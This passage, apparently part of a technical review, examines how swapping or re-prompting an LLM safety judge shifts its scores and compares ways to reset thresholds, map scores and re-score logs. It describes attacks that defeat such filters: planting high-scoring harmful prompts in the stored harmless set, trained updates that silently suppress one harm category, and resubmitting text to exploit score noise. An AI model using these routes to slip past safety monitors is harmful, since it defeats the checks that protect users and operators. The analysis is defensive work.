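The AUROC rule missed nearly all the damage. The general test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, caught most of it but also raised an alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases, because scores can change in ways that don't affect the share above the threshold. The simple count did about as well as the estimate, so an operator with a large set of stored harmless prompts could use the count instead. Neither check needs new labels, but both require that someone has already established that the stored prompts are harmless. Neither measures how many harmful prompts the filter now catches.

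### Resetting the threshold

The simplest repair worked best. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and moved the threshold so that it again flagged 1% of them. In all nine tests of the first phase, this brought the average false-positive rate on other harmless prompts to within 2% of its target (for example, 1.02% instead of 1%).

This reset doesn't restore the old true-positive rate. In the worst case, the rate was 40% before the update and 35% after it, with the threshold reset. Without the reset, the updated filter's rate was 79%, but only because it was flagging much more of everything.

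Other repairs were less reliable. One mapped the new model's hidden states to the old model's so that the probe could keep its threshold. This preserved AUROC, which hadn't needed repair, but often missed the false-positive target by more than a factor of 1.5. Another used unlabelled traffic to reset the threshold so that the probe flagged the same share of prompts as before. This worked while 1% of the traffic was harmful. When that share rose to 5%, the extra harmful prompts ranked near the top, so keeping the flagged share constant required a higher threshold. The false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and detection also dropped.

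An attacker can also exploit the reset. To flag 1% of 1,000 supposedly harmless prompts, the threshold has to sit near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, those prompts take the top ten places, and the new threshold ends up above the score of every genuinely harmless prompt. When Shire and Kim did this, the filter flagged only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. In four of the nine tests, five planted prompts were enough to lower detection by 10 percentage points. The stored prompts therefore need as much protection as the threshold, and an operator who collects them from user reports or public datasets should have someone read the highest-scoring ones before each reset.

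An attacker who controls the model update can do subtler damage. Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm while leaving the others alone. For one of three target categories, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of five attempts without triggering either the AUROC rule or the estimated-rate check. A third check caught these attacks by tracking the detection rate on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, which the operator would keep secret. But Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it.

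### Origin, order and resolution

So far, the new judge has mostly kept the old judge's ranking, and a new threshold has been enough to repair the false-positive rate. That isn't always possible. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three ways in which a judge's scores can change. They write the score of an item *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*),

where *z*(*x*) is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, *w* is the weight of each criterion, *b* is a constant and *g* is an increasing function that converts the total to the final scale.

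- A change of origin is a change in *b*. Every item moves in the same direction and the order stays the same.
- A change of order comes from new weights *w*. Some pairs of items trade places.
- A loss of resolution means that *g* has become nearly flat, so different items get almost the same score.

Zhang and Yang studied judges of research proposals, so applying their work to safety filters is an inference. It seems reasonable because a judge of threats also has to weigh criteria against each other, such as how explicit a message is and whether it singles out a victim. Suppose the old judge gives "I know where you park" 0.72 and a crude joke between friends 0.80, and a new judge gives them 0.85 and 0.60. The old filter could block the joke without blocking the threat, but no threshold lets the new filter do so, because the threat now scores higher than the joke.

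The study used 348 proposals based on submissions to machine learning conferences. Three pairs of models, each an older and a newer version from the same family, scored the proposals with the same prompt. The table gives the results for the main pool of proposals. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

| New version | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Kendall's τ between versions | Top 30% replaced |
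|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (from 3.5) | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
| Gemma 4 (from 3) | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 (from 3.1) | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Zhang and Yang class the Qwen update as mainly a change of origin. The update from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 was a change of order. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. These shifts nearly cancelled out, so the average barely moved even though Gemma 4 replaced 39% of the top proposals.

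Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a safety judge scored 93% of messages at 0.70, a threshold of 0.70 would flag at least 93% of the traffic and a threshold of 0.71 would flag at most 7%. No threshold would flag a share between 7% and 93%.

Mistral-Small 3.2 still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so an operator who read a few of them would probably have noticed nothing wrong. When asked to list defects instead of giving a score, the model found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The failure depended on the prompt and the task. Paraphrasing the prompt restored part of the variation in scores, and on 48 code reviews the model could still tell good work from bad.

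These results don't support a general rule that newer models are stricter. In two further comparisons through commercial interfaces, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, and DeepSeek's "pro" model was more lenient than its "flash" model. Giving both versions the same list of facts about each proposal hardly changed the gap, so differences in knowledge don't seem to explain it.

Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 calls on a small set of typical items before anyone relies on a new judge. The test first checks for lost resolution, for example more than half of the scores falling on a single value. It then checks whether the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same judge, and finally whether more than 10% of decisions at the threshold differ. An operator can recalibrate if the scale's origin has shifted, has to re-score the items if their order has changed, and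 shouldn't deploy a judge that has lost its resolution.

Zhang and Yang settled on these cut-offs after seeing much of their data. A small test can also badly underestimate the disagreement. For the two GPT models, 12.5% of decisions differed on the 48 test items, but 33% differed on the larger pool. The test still gave the right diagnosis, since both figures are above 10%, but an operator would have needed the larger sample to estimate how many decisions would change.

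### Fifteen wordings of one question

Changing the prompt can have the same effects as changing the model. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, Weng, Li and Martin (2026) asked seven general-purpose models whether images were safe, using 15 different wordings. One wording asked for only the letter U for "unsafe" or S for "safe", while others allowed a short reason after the letter. The task and the meaning of the labels stayed the same, and the score was always the probability of U relative to S as the first token.

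On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for a given input varied across the 15 wordings with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and the test set. An image that averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.20 could easily score 0.40 with one prompt and 0.80 with another. Differences in wording between prompts that allowed the same kind of answer accounted for 87% of this variation, so fixing the output format would have left most of it.

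Rewording the prompt can change the order of the items as well as the general level of their scores. For two of the models, the prompt whose probabilities best fit the training data had an AUROC below 0.5, so it ranked safe images above unsafe ones more often than not. Its probabilities fit best because they were less confident when wrong. An operator who selected a prompt by fit alone would have had a judge that no threshold could make useful.

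The models most often got wrong the inputs whose scores varied most. So before making a change, an operator could score a sample with several wordings and have people review the items whose scores differ.

Averaging the scores from all 15 prompts gave better probabilities than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations of model and test set. Averaging three prompts was typically enough to get 60% of the improvement over an ordinary prompt. However, averaging multiplies the number of model calls, and a threshold set on the averaged scores can still give a different false-positive rate on other data. A threshold chosen for a 5% rate on the first test set gave 6.0% on new images from that set and 17.4% on a second set. The models judged images alone in the first set and images with a question in the second, so the increase to 17.4% is closer to the traffic changes discussed earlier than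 to drift caused by rewording.

These models had no special training as safety judges, and models trained for that job with a fixed prompt may be less sensitive. But in the rule-order tests described earlier, even judges trained to apply written policies changed some verdicts when the same rules came in a different order.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured the effect on error rates directly. The benchmark gives each model the same instructions and about 1,400 texts from seven existing safety datasets, half harmful and half harmless. Hu then reworded the policy for four general-purpose models on three of the datasets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the model's main type of error, either flagging too much or missing harm, stayed the same.

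This is less reassuring than it sounds, because it shows only which kind of error was more common. According to Weng and colleagues, the same rewording in Hu's study changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points. If a model's false-alarm rate rose from 40% to 88%, it would still count as a model that flags too much, but its operator would have to deal with more than twice as many false alarms.

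An even smaller edit could change which kind of error was more common. The prompt offered the answers as "(A)" for flagging a text and "(B)" for leaving it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, this happened in four of the 12 combinations, all involving Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B. These two models apparently tend to choose one letter or position regardless of what it stands for. An operator might make such an edit without thinking of it as a change to the filter.

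Changing the model while keeping the prompt made an even larger difference. Each model flagged a text when it gave "(A)" a higher probability than "(B)", which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. At that threshold, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless texts and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless texts and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Switching a filter from Llama to OLMo without adjusting the threshold would therefore let through more than half of the harmful texts, though it would also block far fewer harmless ones.

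Even making the scores more accurate can cause drift. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident and corrected this by dividing each model's log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "(A)" to that of "(B)") by a constant between 2.7 and 9.0. This doesn't change the order of the texts or any decision at a threshold of 0.5. But with a divisor of 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71, so a filter that blocks at 0.90 would no longer block that text.

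### A prompt that nearly tripled the error rate

A threshold can lose its meaning even if the operator chose it with a statistical guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on a model that answers multiple-choice science questions when its uncertainty score is low and otherwise declines. They used labelled questions to choose a threshold intended to keep at most 10% of the given answers wrong, then changed the prompt and kept the threshold.

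| Prompt | Wrong answers, old threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Wrong answers, new threshold | Questions answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 87% | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 90% | 7.8% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 67% | 6.7% | 36% |

The formal wording barely changed the error rate, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 20.3%, twice the permitted maximum. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the rate under the default prompt typically varied by only about two percentage points between random splits of the data. The guarantee was valid only for scores from the default prompt.

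Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to greater uncertainty in the model's answers under the reasoning prompt. This explains why the model answered fewer questions, but not why more of its answers were wrong. If every uncertainty score had simply gone up, the model would have answered only the questions it had previously been most confident about, and its error rate should have fallen. Instead, wrong answers rose from about 6% of all questions to about 14%. More wrong answers must have had low uncertainty scores, either because the model chose worse answers or because the score separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

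This looks more like a change of order than a change of origin. That would also explain why, after a new threshold brought the error rate back within the limit, the model answered only 36% of the questions, fewer than half as many as under the default prompt.

A safety filter works in a similar way if it allows or blocks items when its judge is confident and sends the rest to review. If the comparison holds, adding "think step by step" to the judge's prompt could both increase wrong automatic decisions and lengthen the review queue. The test covered one small model, Qwen3-4B, and three prompts, so it shows that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

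### The same judge, called twice

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a judge that writes out its score may give the same item a different score on a second call, even if its prompt and model haven't changed. A log normally holds only one call per item, so the stored score is just one of the scores the judge might have given.

Variation in scores between calls matters most near the threshold. Suppose a message's scores would average 0.58 over many calls, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.60, the filter would flag the message about 34% of the time, and two calls would give different decisions about 45% of the time. A replay reads the same stored score each time, so it always gives the same decision for this message. It correctly shows what the filter would have done with that score, but not what it would do if the message arrived again.

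Some judges are much noisier than others. Zhang and Yang ran their judges with moderate randomness and had each one score the whole pool twice. The two rankings agreed with a Kendall's τ of 0.68 to 0.82 for most of the models, but only 0.34 for Mistral-Small 3.1. That model was the baseline for its successor, so part of the large turnover between the two versions was noise already present in the older one. The new version replaced 59% of the top proposals, only 14 percentage points more than the turnover between two runs of the same version. For Gemma, the new version replaced 39%, which was 35 points more than the turnover between two runs.

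Switching off the randomness removes most of this noise. Hu's models always gave their most likely answer, and their error rates varied by at most about one percentage point across three runs. Small differences can remain because different computer chips round numbers differently. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of graphics processor, its hidden states were identical at only one of 17 layers. But the false-positive rate changed by less than 0.3% of its value, so these rounding differences probably matter only for items very close to the threshold.

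One draw per item is usually enough to estimate totals. The live filter also acts on a single call, so with thousands of items the number of flags in a replay is a fair estimate of what the same judge would produce on similar traffic. A single draw is less reliable for individual items. A message may have scored 0.61 by chance, so the log isn't enough evidence to tell its author that the new threshold of 0.62 "would have allowed it".

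Noise also helps persistent users, because identical text may get a lower score on the next attempt. An operator can prevent this by reusing the first score whenever someone resubmits the text.

When an operator compares two judges, some decisions differ only because the same judge can decide differently from one run to the next. Suppose the old and new judges disagree on 180 of 10,000 stored messages. If two runs of the old judge disagree on 150, most of those 180 changes could be noise, but if they disagree on only five, nearly all of the changes come from the new judge. The log has only one score for each message, so to estimate the noise, the operator has to run the old judge again on a sample of stored messages before the provider retires the model.

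## Can an old threshold or old scores be carried over to a new judge?

Suppose an operator tests a range of thresholds on last month's stored scores, finds that 0.80 flags 1% of harmless messages, and uses that threshold for a new judge. The 1% figure is correct for the old judge, but the new judge might flag 0.2% or 5% of harmless messages at the same threshold, and the operator can't determine the actual rate from the log.

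The right threshold can differ widely even between models built for the same job. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when an assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% differed by more than a factor of three across the six. In the worst case, Gemma-3-270M lost 28 points of F1 when run at a threshold meant for another model.

There are four remedies, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

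| Remedy | What the new judge has to score | What the operator gets | What it assumes about the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Stored harmless items | The old false-positive rate | Harmless traffic still resembles the stored items |
| Map the scores | Unlabelled items | The old share of flags at every threshold | The share of harmful items hasn't changed |
| Calibrate to probabilities | Labelled items | Scores that mean a chance of harm | A given score still goes with the same chance of harm |
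| Re-score the log | Some or all of the log | The new judge's own decisions | Future traffic resembles the log |

### A new threshold from harmless items

The remedy that worked best in Shire and Kim's tests also takes the least effort. It is to score stored harmless messages with the new judge and move the threshold until the new judge flags the same share of them as the old one did. With 1,000 messages and a target of 1%, the threshold goes at the tenth-highest score. If that score was 0.80 with the old judge and is 0.91 with the new one, the threshold moves from 0.80 to 0.91.

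Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the true-positive rate, so the operator also has to run the new judge on labelled harmful messages. If the old judge caught 70 of 100 at a threshold of 0.80, the new one might catch 55 or 85 at 0.91.

The new threshold also depends on only about ten of the 1,000 scores. If the operator reset it many times, using a different set of 1,000 harmless messages each time, the true false-positive rate would be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases.

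A larger set doesn't help if it contains the wrong kind of message. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study of probes in which resetting the threshold restored the false-positive rate only when the harmless inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in a guardrail that compares texts by similarity. Its threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. By the rule of three, the true rate on such replies was probably below 1.6%. But when the requests were of new kinds and the source material was in new formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Raising the threshold to that level had also reduced detection for Luna from 11 of 19 cases to one.

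### When the thresholds belong to someone else

Resetting the threshold is simple if the operator controls it. Companies that sell scores have a harder problem, because each customer chooses its own thresholds and may have written many rules that depend on them.

Sift, a fraud-detection company, gives online events a score from 0 to 100, and a customer might block everything above 95. *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* (Dadok, 2018) explains that a new model with a better AUROC can still disrupt that customer's work by scoring more events above 95. The extra events may be fraud that the old model missed or may come from good customers.

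Before a launch, Sift estimates the relative change in the share of events above each whole-number threshold. A relative measure is better than an absolute one here because a rise of one percentage point in the share of traffic sent to review gives reviewers 5% more work if the share was 20%, but triples their work if it was 0.5%. Sift calculates a confidence interval for each change and raises a warning only if the whole interval lies outside an acceptable range. It then either converts the new scores or recommends new thresholds to the customer.

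Sift ran the two models on separate samples of events, so differences between the samples added noise. An operator who has stored items can run the new judge on the same items the old judge scored, which removes that noise and shows which decisions change.

### Giving the new scores the old distribution

Quantile mapping converts each score from the new judge to the old judge's score at the same percentile, so every old threshold still flags the same share of traffic. For example, an item that scores above 98% of traffic with the new judge receives the score that was above 98% of traffic with the old judge.

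Suppose 97% of the new judge's scores are below 0.80 and 98% are below 0.90, while the matching values for the old judge are 0.70 and 0.76. A new score of 0.85 is halfway between 0.80 and 0.90, so it becomes 0.73, halfway between 0.70 and 0.76. The general formula is

*T*(*y*) = *r*ᵢ + (*y* − *s*ᵢ) × (*r*ᵢ₊₁ − *r*ᵢ)/(*s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ),

where *y* is the new score, *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ₊₁ are the new judge's quantiles on either side of it, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ₊₁ are the old judge's quantiles at the same ranks.

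The formula comes from *MUSE* (Correia, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that Feedzai, another fraud-detection company, uses to serve scores to banks. The mapping needs no labels, which matters in fraud detection because labels arrive late or not at all. It keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't change how well the judge ranks them.

The number of items needed depends on how rarely the filter flags something. If the filter should flag a share *a* of traffic, and the operator will accept a relative error of *δ*, the required number of items is about

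*n* = *z*²(1 − *a*)/(*δ*²*a*),

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a flag rate of 1% and a relative error of 20%, that is about 9,500 items. For a flag rate of 0.1%, it is about 96,000. In both cases the sample contains about 96 items above the threshold, so roughly 100 such items are enough for a relative error of 20%, however large the log is. The same formula applies to a threshold reset, where *a* is the false-positive rate. With only ten items above the threshold, the relative error is about 60%.

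### What happened at Feedzai

In MUSE, several models score a transaction, the system combines their scores, and a quantile mapping converts the result to a fixed distribution. All clients usually share this distribution, but each has its own mapping because their transactions differ.

A new client has no past scores, so Feedzai starts with a default mapping based on the models' training data. In one case, the default put about 18 times as many of the client's transactions in the top tenth of the scale as the target distribution specified. The share between 0.7 and 0.8 was about three times too high. After 15 days and more than a million transactions, Feedzai fitted a mapping to the client's own traffic, and the error between 0.7 and 0.8 dropped to 7%.

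In a second case, Feedzai added a third model to an ensemble of two, and Correia and colleagues compared the new ensemble's scores under the old mapping and a refitted one. With the old mapping, the lowest tenth of the scale held about 35% more transactions than it should have, and every higher tenth held too few. Most thresholds would therefore have produced fewer alerts, although a figure caption in the paper describes too many alerts at some thresholds. With the refitted mapping, the scores stayed close to the target.

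The new ensemble caught 1.1 percentage points more fraud at a false-positive rate of 1%. This gain came from the added model, not from the mapping, which doesn't change the ranking. According to Feedzai, the mapping allowed the ensemble to launch ten weeks earlier because no client had to change its thresholds.

### The same number of flags, but different items

Keeping the number of flags constant is useful if a fixed team has to read them, but like resetting a threshold on unlabelled traffic, it fails when the share of harmful items rises. If the filter always flags 2% of traffic and an attack makes 5% of messages harmful, it will miss at least 60% of the harmful messages.

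Feedzai currently fits new mappings when it deploys a change, so a wave of fraud between deployments can still raise the number of alerts. Correia and colleagues plan to refit automatically when the distribution of scores drifts. A safety filter that did this would need a way to tell drift from an attack, which also changes the distribution. An attacker could also exploit the refit. In Shire and Kim's tests of a similar method, planting chosen prompts in 2% of the unlabelled traffic left the filter catching less than 2% of harmful prompts.

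An operator can avoid the first problem by scoring the same stored items with both judges, which makes the share of harmful items the same in both distributions. The operator can also avoid it by basing the mapping only on confirmed harmless items, so that each mapped score corresponds to a false-positive rate. Shire and Kim cite work by Berlin that does this for a security detector at every release.

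Even a perfect mapping doesn't keep the same items above the threshold. *Rank Distillation*, a blog post from the credit-scoring company FICO, compares the top 1% of cases from an old fraud model with the top 1% from its replacement. The new group contained 150% more "chip fallback" transactions, in which a terminal can't read a card's chip and uses the magnetic stripe instead. A rule written for the old mix of cases might work badly on the new one, even though the number of cases is the same.

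FICO addresses this with rank distillation, which trains the new model on labels while penalising large departures from the old model's scores. The increase in chip fallback cases was then only 5%, and FICO reports a similar overall improvement in detection. Only operators who train their own judge can use this method, and it would be a poor choice if the old scores were wrong.

### Turning scores into probabilities

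A score is calibrated if it equals the actual chance of harm, so that 70% of the items that score 0.70 are harmful. Operators who calibrate both judges can keep a threshold based on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For example, if a miss is as bad as ten false alarms, the earlier cut-off of 1 in 11 applies to both judges.

Using the same threshold for two calibrated judges doesn't preserve the operating point. If 1% of messages are harmful, a judge that scores every message 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, but it never reaches a threshold of 1 in 11 and catches nothing. A better judge might be equally well calibrated and catch most of the harmful messages at that threshold.

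Calibration normally requires labels. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides log odds by a constant, as described earlier, and fits that constant to labelled items. In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine early safety judges on twelve benchmarks and found that many gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. Even for the best models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on chatbots' answers.

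The calibration gap also depended heavily on the test. For the original Llama Guard, it was 9% on one set of prompts and 68% on a set of harmful requests, so a single constant fitted to the first set couldn't have corrected the scores on both. On jailbreaks, the model WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a gap of 34.9%, so a judge can classify well even when its scores are poor estimates of probability.

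Liu, Huang and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for judging chatbots' answers, and contextual calibration for judging users' prompts. Contextual calibration measures a model's bias towards one answer by giving it an input with no content. It needs no labelled items, but it corrects only that bias.

A change in the share of harmful items makes calibrated scores wrong even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the operator calibrates a judge on a test set that is half harmful, then uses it on traffic that is 1% harmful. A score of 0.90 now means a chance of only about 8%. If the harmful and harmless items are otherwise like those in the test set, a formula that Feedzai uses gives the correct value without new labels:

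corrected score = *βy*/(1 − (1 − *β*)*y*).

Here *y* is the original score and *β* is the fraction of harmless items kept when making the test set. Live traffic has 99 harmless items for each harmful one and the test set has equal numbers of each, so *β* is 1/99. Feedzai needs this correction because it trains its models on as little as 2% of legitimate transactions. On one client's live data, the correction reduced the ensemble's calibration error by 91%.

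### Choosing the threshold again with labels

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a threshold will carry over. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested Jev, the safety judge in an earlier example, and Laya, an openly available model. Both models choose among options supplied by the user. In the main tests, they had to work out what a user was asking an assistant to do. They acted alone when they were confident and left the other cases to a person. The threshold was meant to keep at least 95% of the automatic decisions correct.

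A threshold chosen on English requests reliably met the target of 95% correct automatic decisions in only 8 of the other 51 language versions of the test, even though Jev was well calibrated in all 52, with an average gap of at most 3%. In English, 96.2% of the automatic decisions were correct, 1.2 percentage points above the target. The threshold missed the target in every language where accuracy was lower than in English by at least that much.

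The alternative is to choose the threshold again on labelled items from the new conditions, with an allowance for sampling error. Brom compared Learn then Test, which makes this allowance, with the simple rule of taking the lowest threshold whose measured accuracy reached the target. A method failed a test if more than 5% of its calibration samples led to a threshold that missed the target. Across 190 tests, the simple rule failed 147 and Learn then Test failed none.

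Brom also calculates the fewest labels that could support a threshold under a similar rule, which uses a lower bound for accuracy. For 95% accuracy, the minimum is 58 labelled items above the threshold, all of them correct. For 99% accuracy, it is 298. Calibrating the scores first with temperature scaling hardly reduces the labelling needed, because these rules depend on the order of the scores, which temperature scaling mostly leaves unchanged.

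Brom then tested several repairs on streams of 9,000 requests. Partway through each stream, either new types of request appeared, the language changed from Portuguese to English, or two pairs of labels swapped meanings. The table shows how often accuracy was below 95% in the 500-item periods after the change.

| Repair | New types of request | New language | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 3% | 96% |
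| Retrain the model, then choose a new threshold | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Re-estimate accuracy at each confidence level | 57% | 0% | 38% |
| Choose a new threshold for every period | 37% | 0% | 21% |

The language change hardly affected the model, so there was little to repair. Setting a new threshold for every period worked best for the other two changes, but people had to review 302 and 572 of every 1,000 requests, compared with 110 and 133 for the retraining method. A new threshold cannot make up for what the model has not learned, and even the best repair left accuracy below the target in 37% of the periods after new types of request appeared.

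The retraining method is the closest to replacing a judge because it changes the model itself. It did badly partly because it was slow to detect the problem, and partly because it chose its new threshold using recent labels, which came mostly from difficult requests that the old model had passed to people. When Brom chose the threshold on items that hadn't been used for retraining, this fixed the method for new types of request but not for swapped labels. Fixing it for swapped labels took a stricter threshold search, and weights for each item's chance of having been labelled. An operator with a new judge should therefore choose its threshold on labelled items that the judge didn't train on, and correct for how those items were selected.

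### Two messages with the same old score

Suppose the old judge gave both "I know where you park" and "you're dead next round" a score of 0.72, and the new judge gives the first 0.85 and the second 0.30. With a threshold of 0.60, the new filter flags the first message and allows the second.

No conversion of the old scores can reproduce those two decisions. Both messages scored 0.72, so any formula based on that score gives them the same result, and the filter would flag both or allow both. More data or a more complicated formula wouldn't change this. Likewise, if the new judge gives two messages the same score, no formula can recover two different old decisions from it.

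In practice, such disagreements can account for most of the difference between two judges. Zhang and Yang fitted the best conversion that preserved the order of the scores, and it removed less than 8% of the item-by-item variation between versions.

A conversion can still predict how many messages the new judge would flag. Suppose the log has 100 messages with an old score of 0.72, and the new judge would flag 70 of them. An operator who estimates that share from a sample can predict the length of next month's review queue. But a rule based only on the old score has to treat all 100 messages the same way, so it would disagree with the new judge on at least 30. The operator would have to run the new judge on the messages to find out which 70 it would flag.

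### How many messages to re-score

Re-scoring a log of 100,000 messages takes at least 100,000 calls, and 600,000 if the judge makes a separate call for each of six categories. An operator can often learn enough by re-scoring a stratified sample, with a different sampling rate for each range of old scores.

Suppose the old filter flagged 1,500 of the 100,000 messages at a threshold of 0.80, and the operator resets the threshold to 0.91 for the new judge. The operator re-scores all 1,500 flagged messages and 1,000 from each of two lower-scoring groups.

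| Old score | Messages | Re-scored | Flagged in the sample | Estimated flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
| 0.40 to below 0.80 | 8,500 | 1,000 | 60 | 510 |
| 0.80 or above | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,500 | – | 1,890 |

With 3,500 calls, or 21,000 at six calls per message, the operator can estimate that the new filter would flag about 1,890 messages. That is only 390 more than before, but about 990 decisions would change, with 690 messages gaining a flag and 300 losing one.

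Most of the uncertainty comes from the lowest group, where the estimate of 180 flagged messages is based on only two and has a 95% interval of about 20 to 650. If the operator can pay for more calls, about two-thirds should go to the lowest group and the rest to the middle one. The lowest group should be included even though its scores look safe, because it contains any harmful messages that the old judge completely failed to recognise.

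Sampling sometimes saves too little to be worth doing. Brom puts the price of Jev at 1.6 cents per 1,000 short decisions, so re-scoring all 100,000 messages would cost about $1.60. Having people read the 990 changed messages would cost far more. Sampling makes more sense when the judge is a large model, the written policy is long or the items are whole conversations.

Re-scoring works only for messages whose text the operator has kept. It shows what the new judge would decide but doesn't establish whether those decisions are better than the old judge's.

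### Two judges in one log

If the operator replaces the judge partway through a month, a threshold sweep over the whole month's log gives the wrong false-positive rate for the new judge. It can also make two accurate judges look inaccurate. Suppose the old judge gave a harmful message 0.60 and a harmless one 0.20, while the new judge gave another harmful message 0.95 and another harmless one 0.70. Each judge scored its harmful message above its harmless one, so each has a threshold that separates the two. But no single threshold gets all four right, because the new judge's harmless message (0.70) scored higher than the old judge's harmful one (0.60).

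The operator should group the records by judge version and prompt, and run a separate threshold sweep on each group. To predict the filter's future decisions, the operator should use only scores from the current judge, which can include older messages once that judge has re-scored them. The operator may also apply a threshold of 0.80 to the old judge's scores and 0.91 to the new judge's and add up the decisions, but the total describes a month in which both judges were used and doesn't predict the next month.

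Comparing the two halves of the month doesn't isolate the effect of the new judge either, because the traffic may also have changed. Suppose the filter flagged 200 messages a day before the switch and 300 a day after it. The operator runs the new judge on a set of stored messages, and it flags 240 where the old judge flagged 200. If the judges differ by the same factor on old and new messages, the new judge accounts for a factor of 1.2 in the increase, and the change in traffic accounts for the remaining factor of 1.25.

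The operator should group records by version label, not by date, because two versions may run at the same time. Feedzai, for example, introduces updates gradually, so some of its servers use the old version for a while after others have switched.

Quantile mapping makes mixed logs harder to recognise because it gives both judges' scores the same distribution. A chart of daily scores could look steady through the switch even though the judges disagree about many individual messages. The log should therefore keep the raw score and the mapping version next to the mapped score. The raw scores also let the operator apply a corrected mapping later without calling the judge again.
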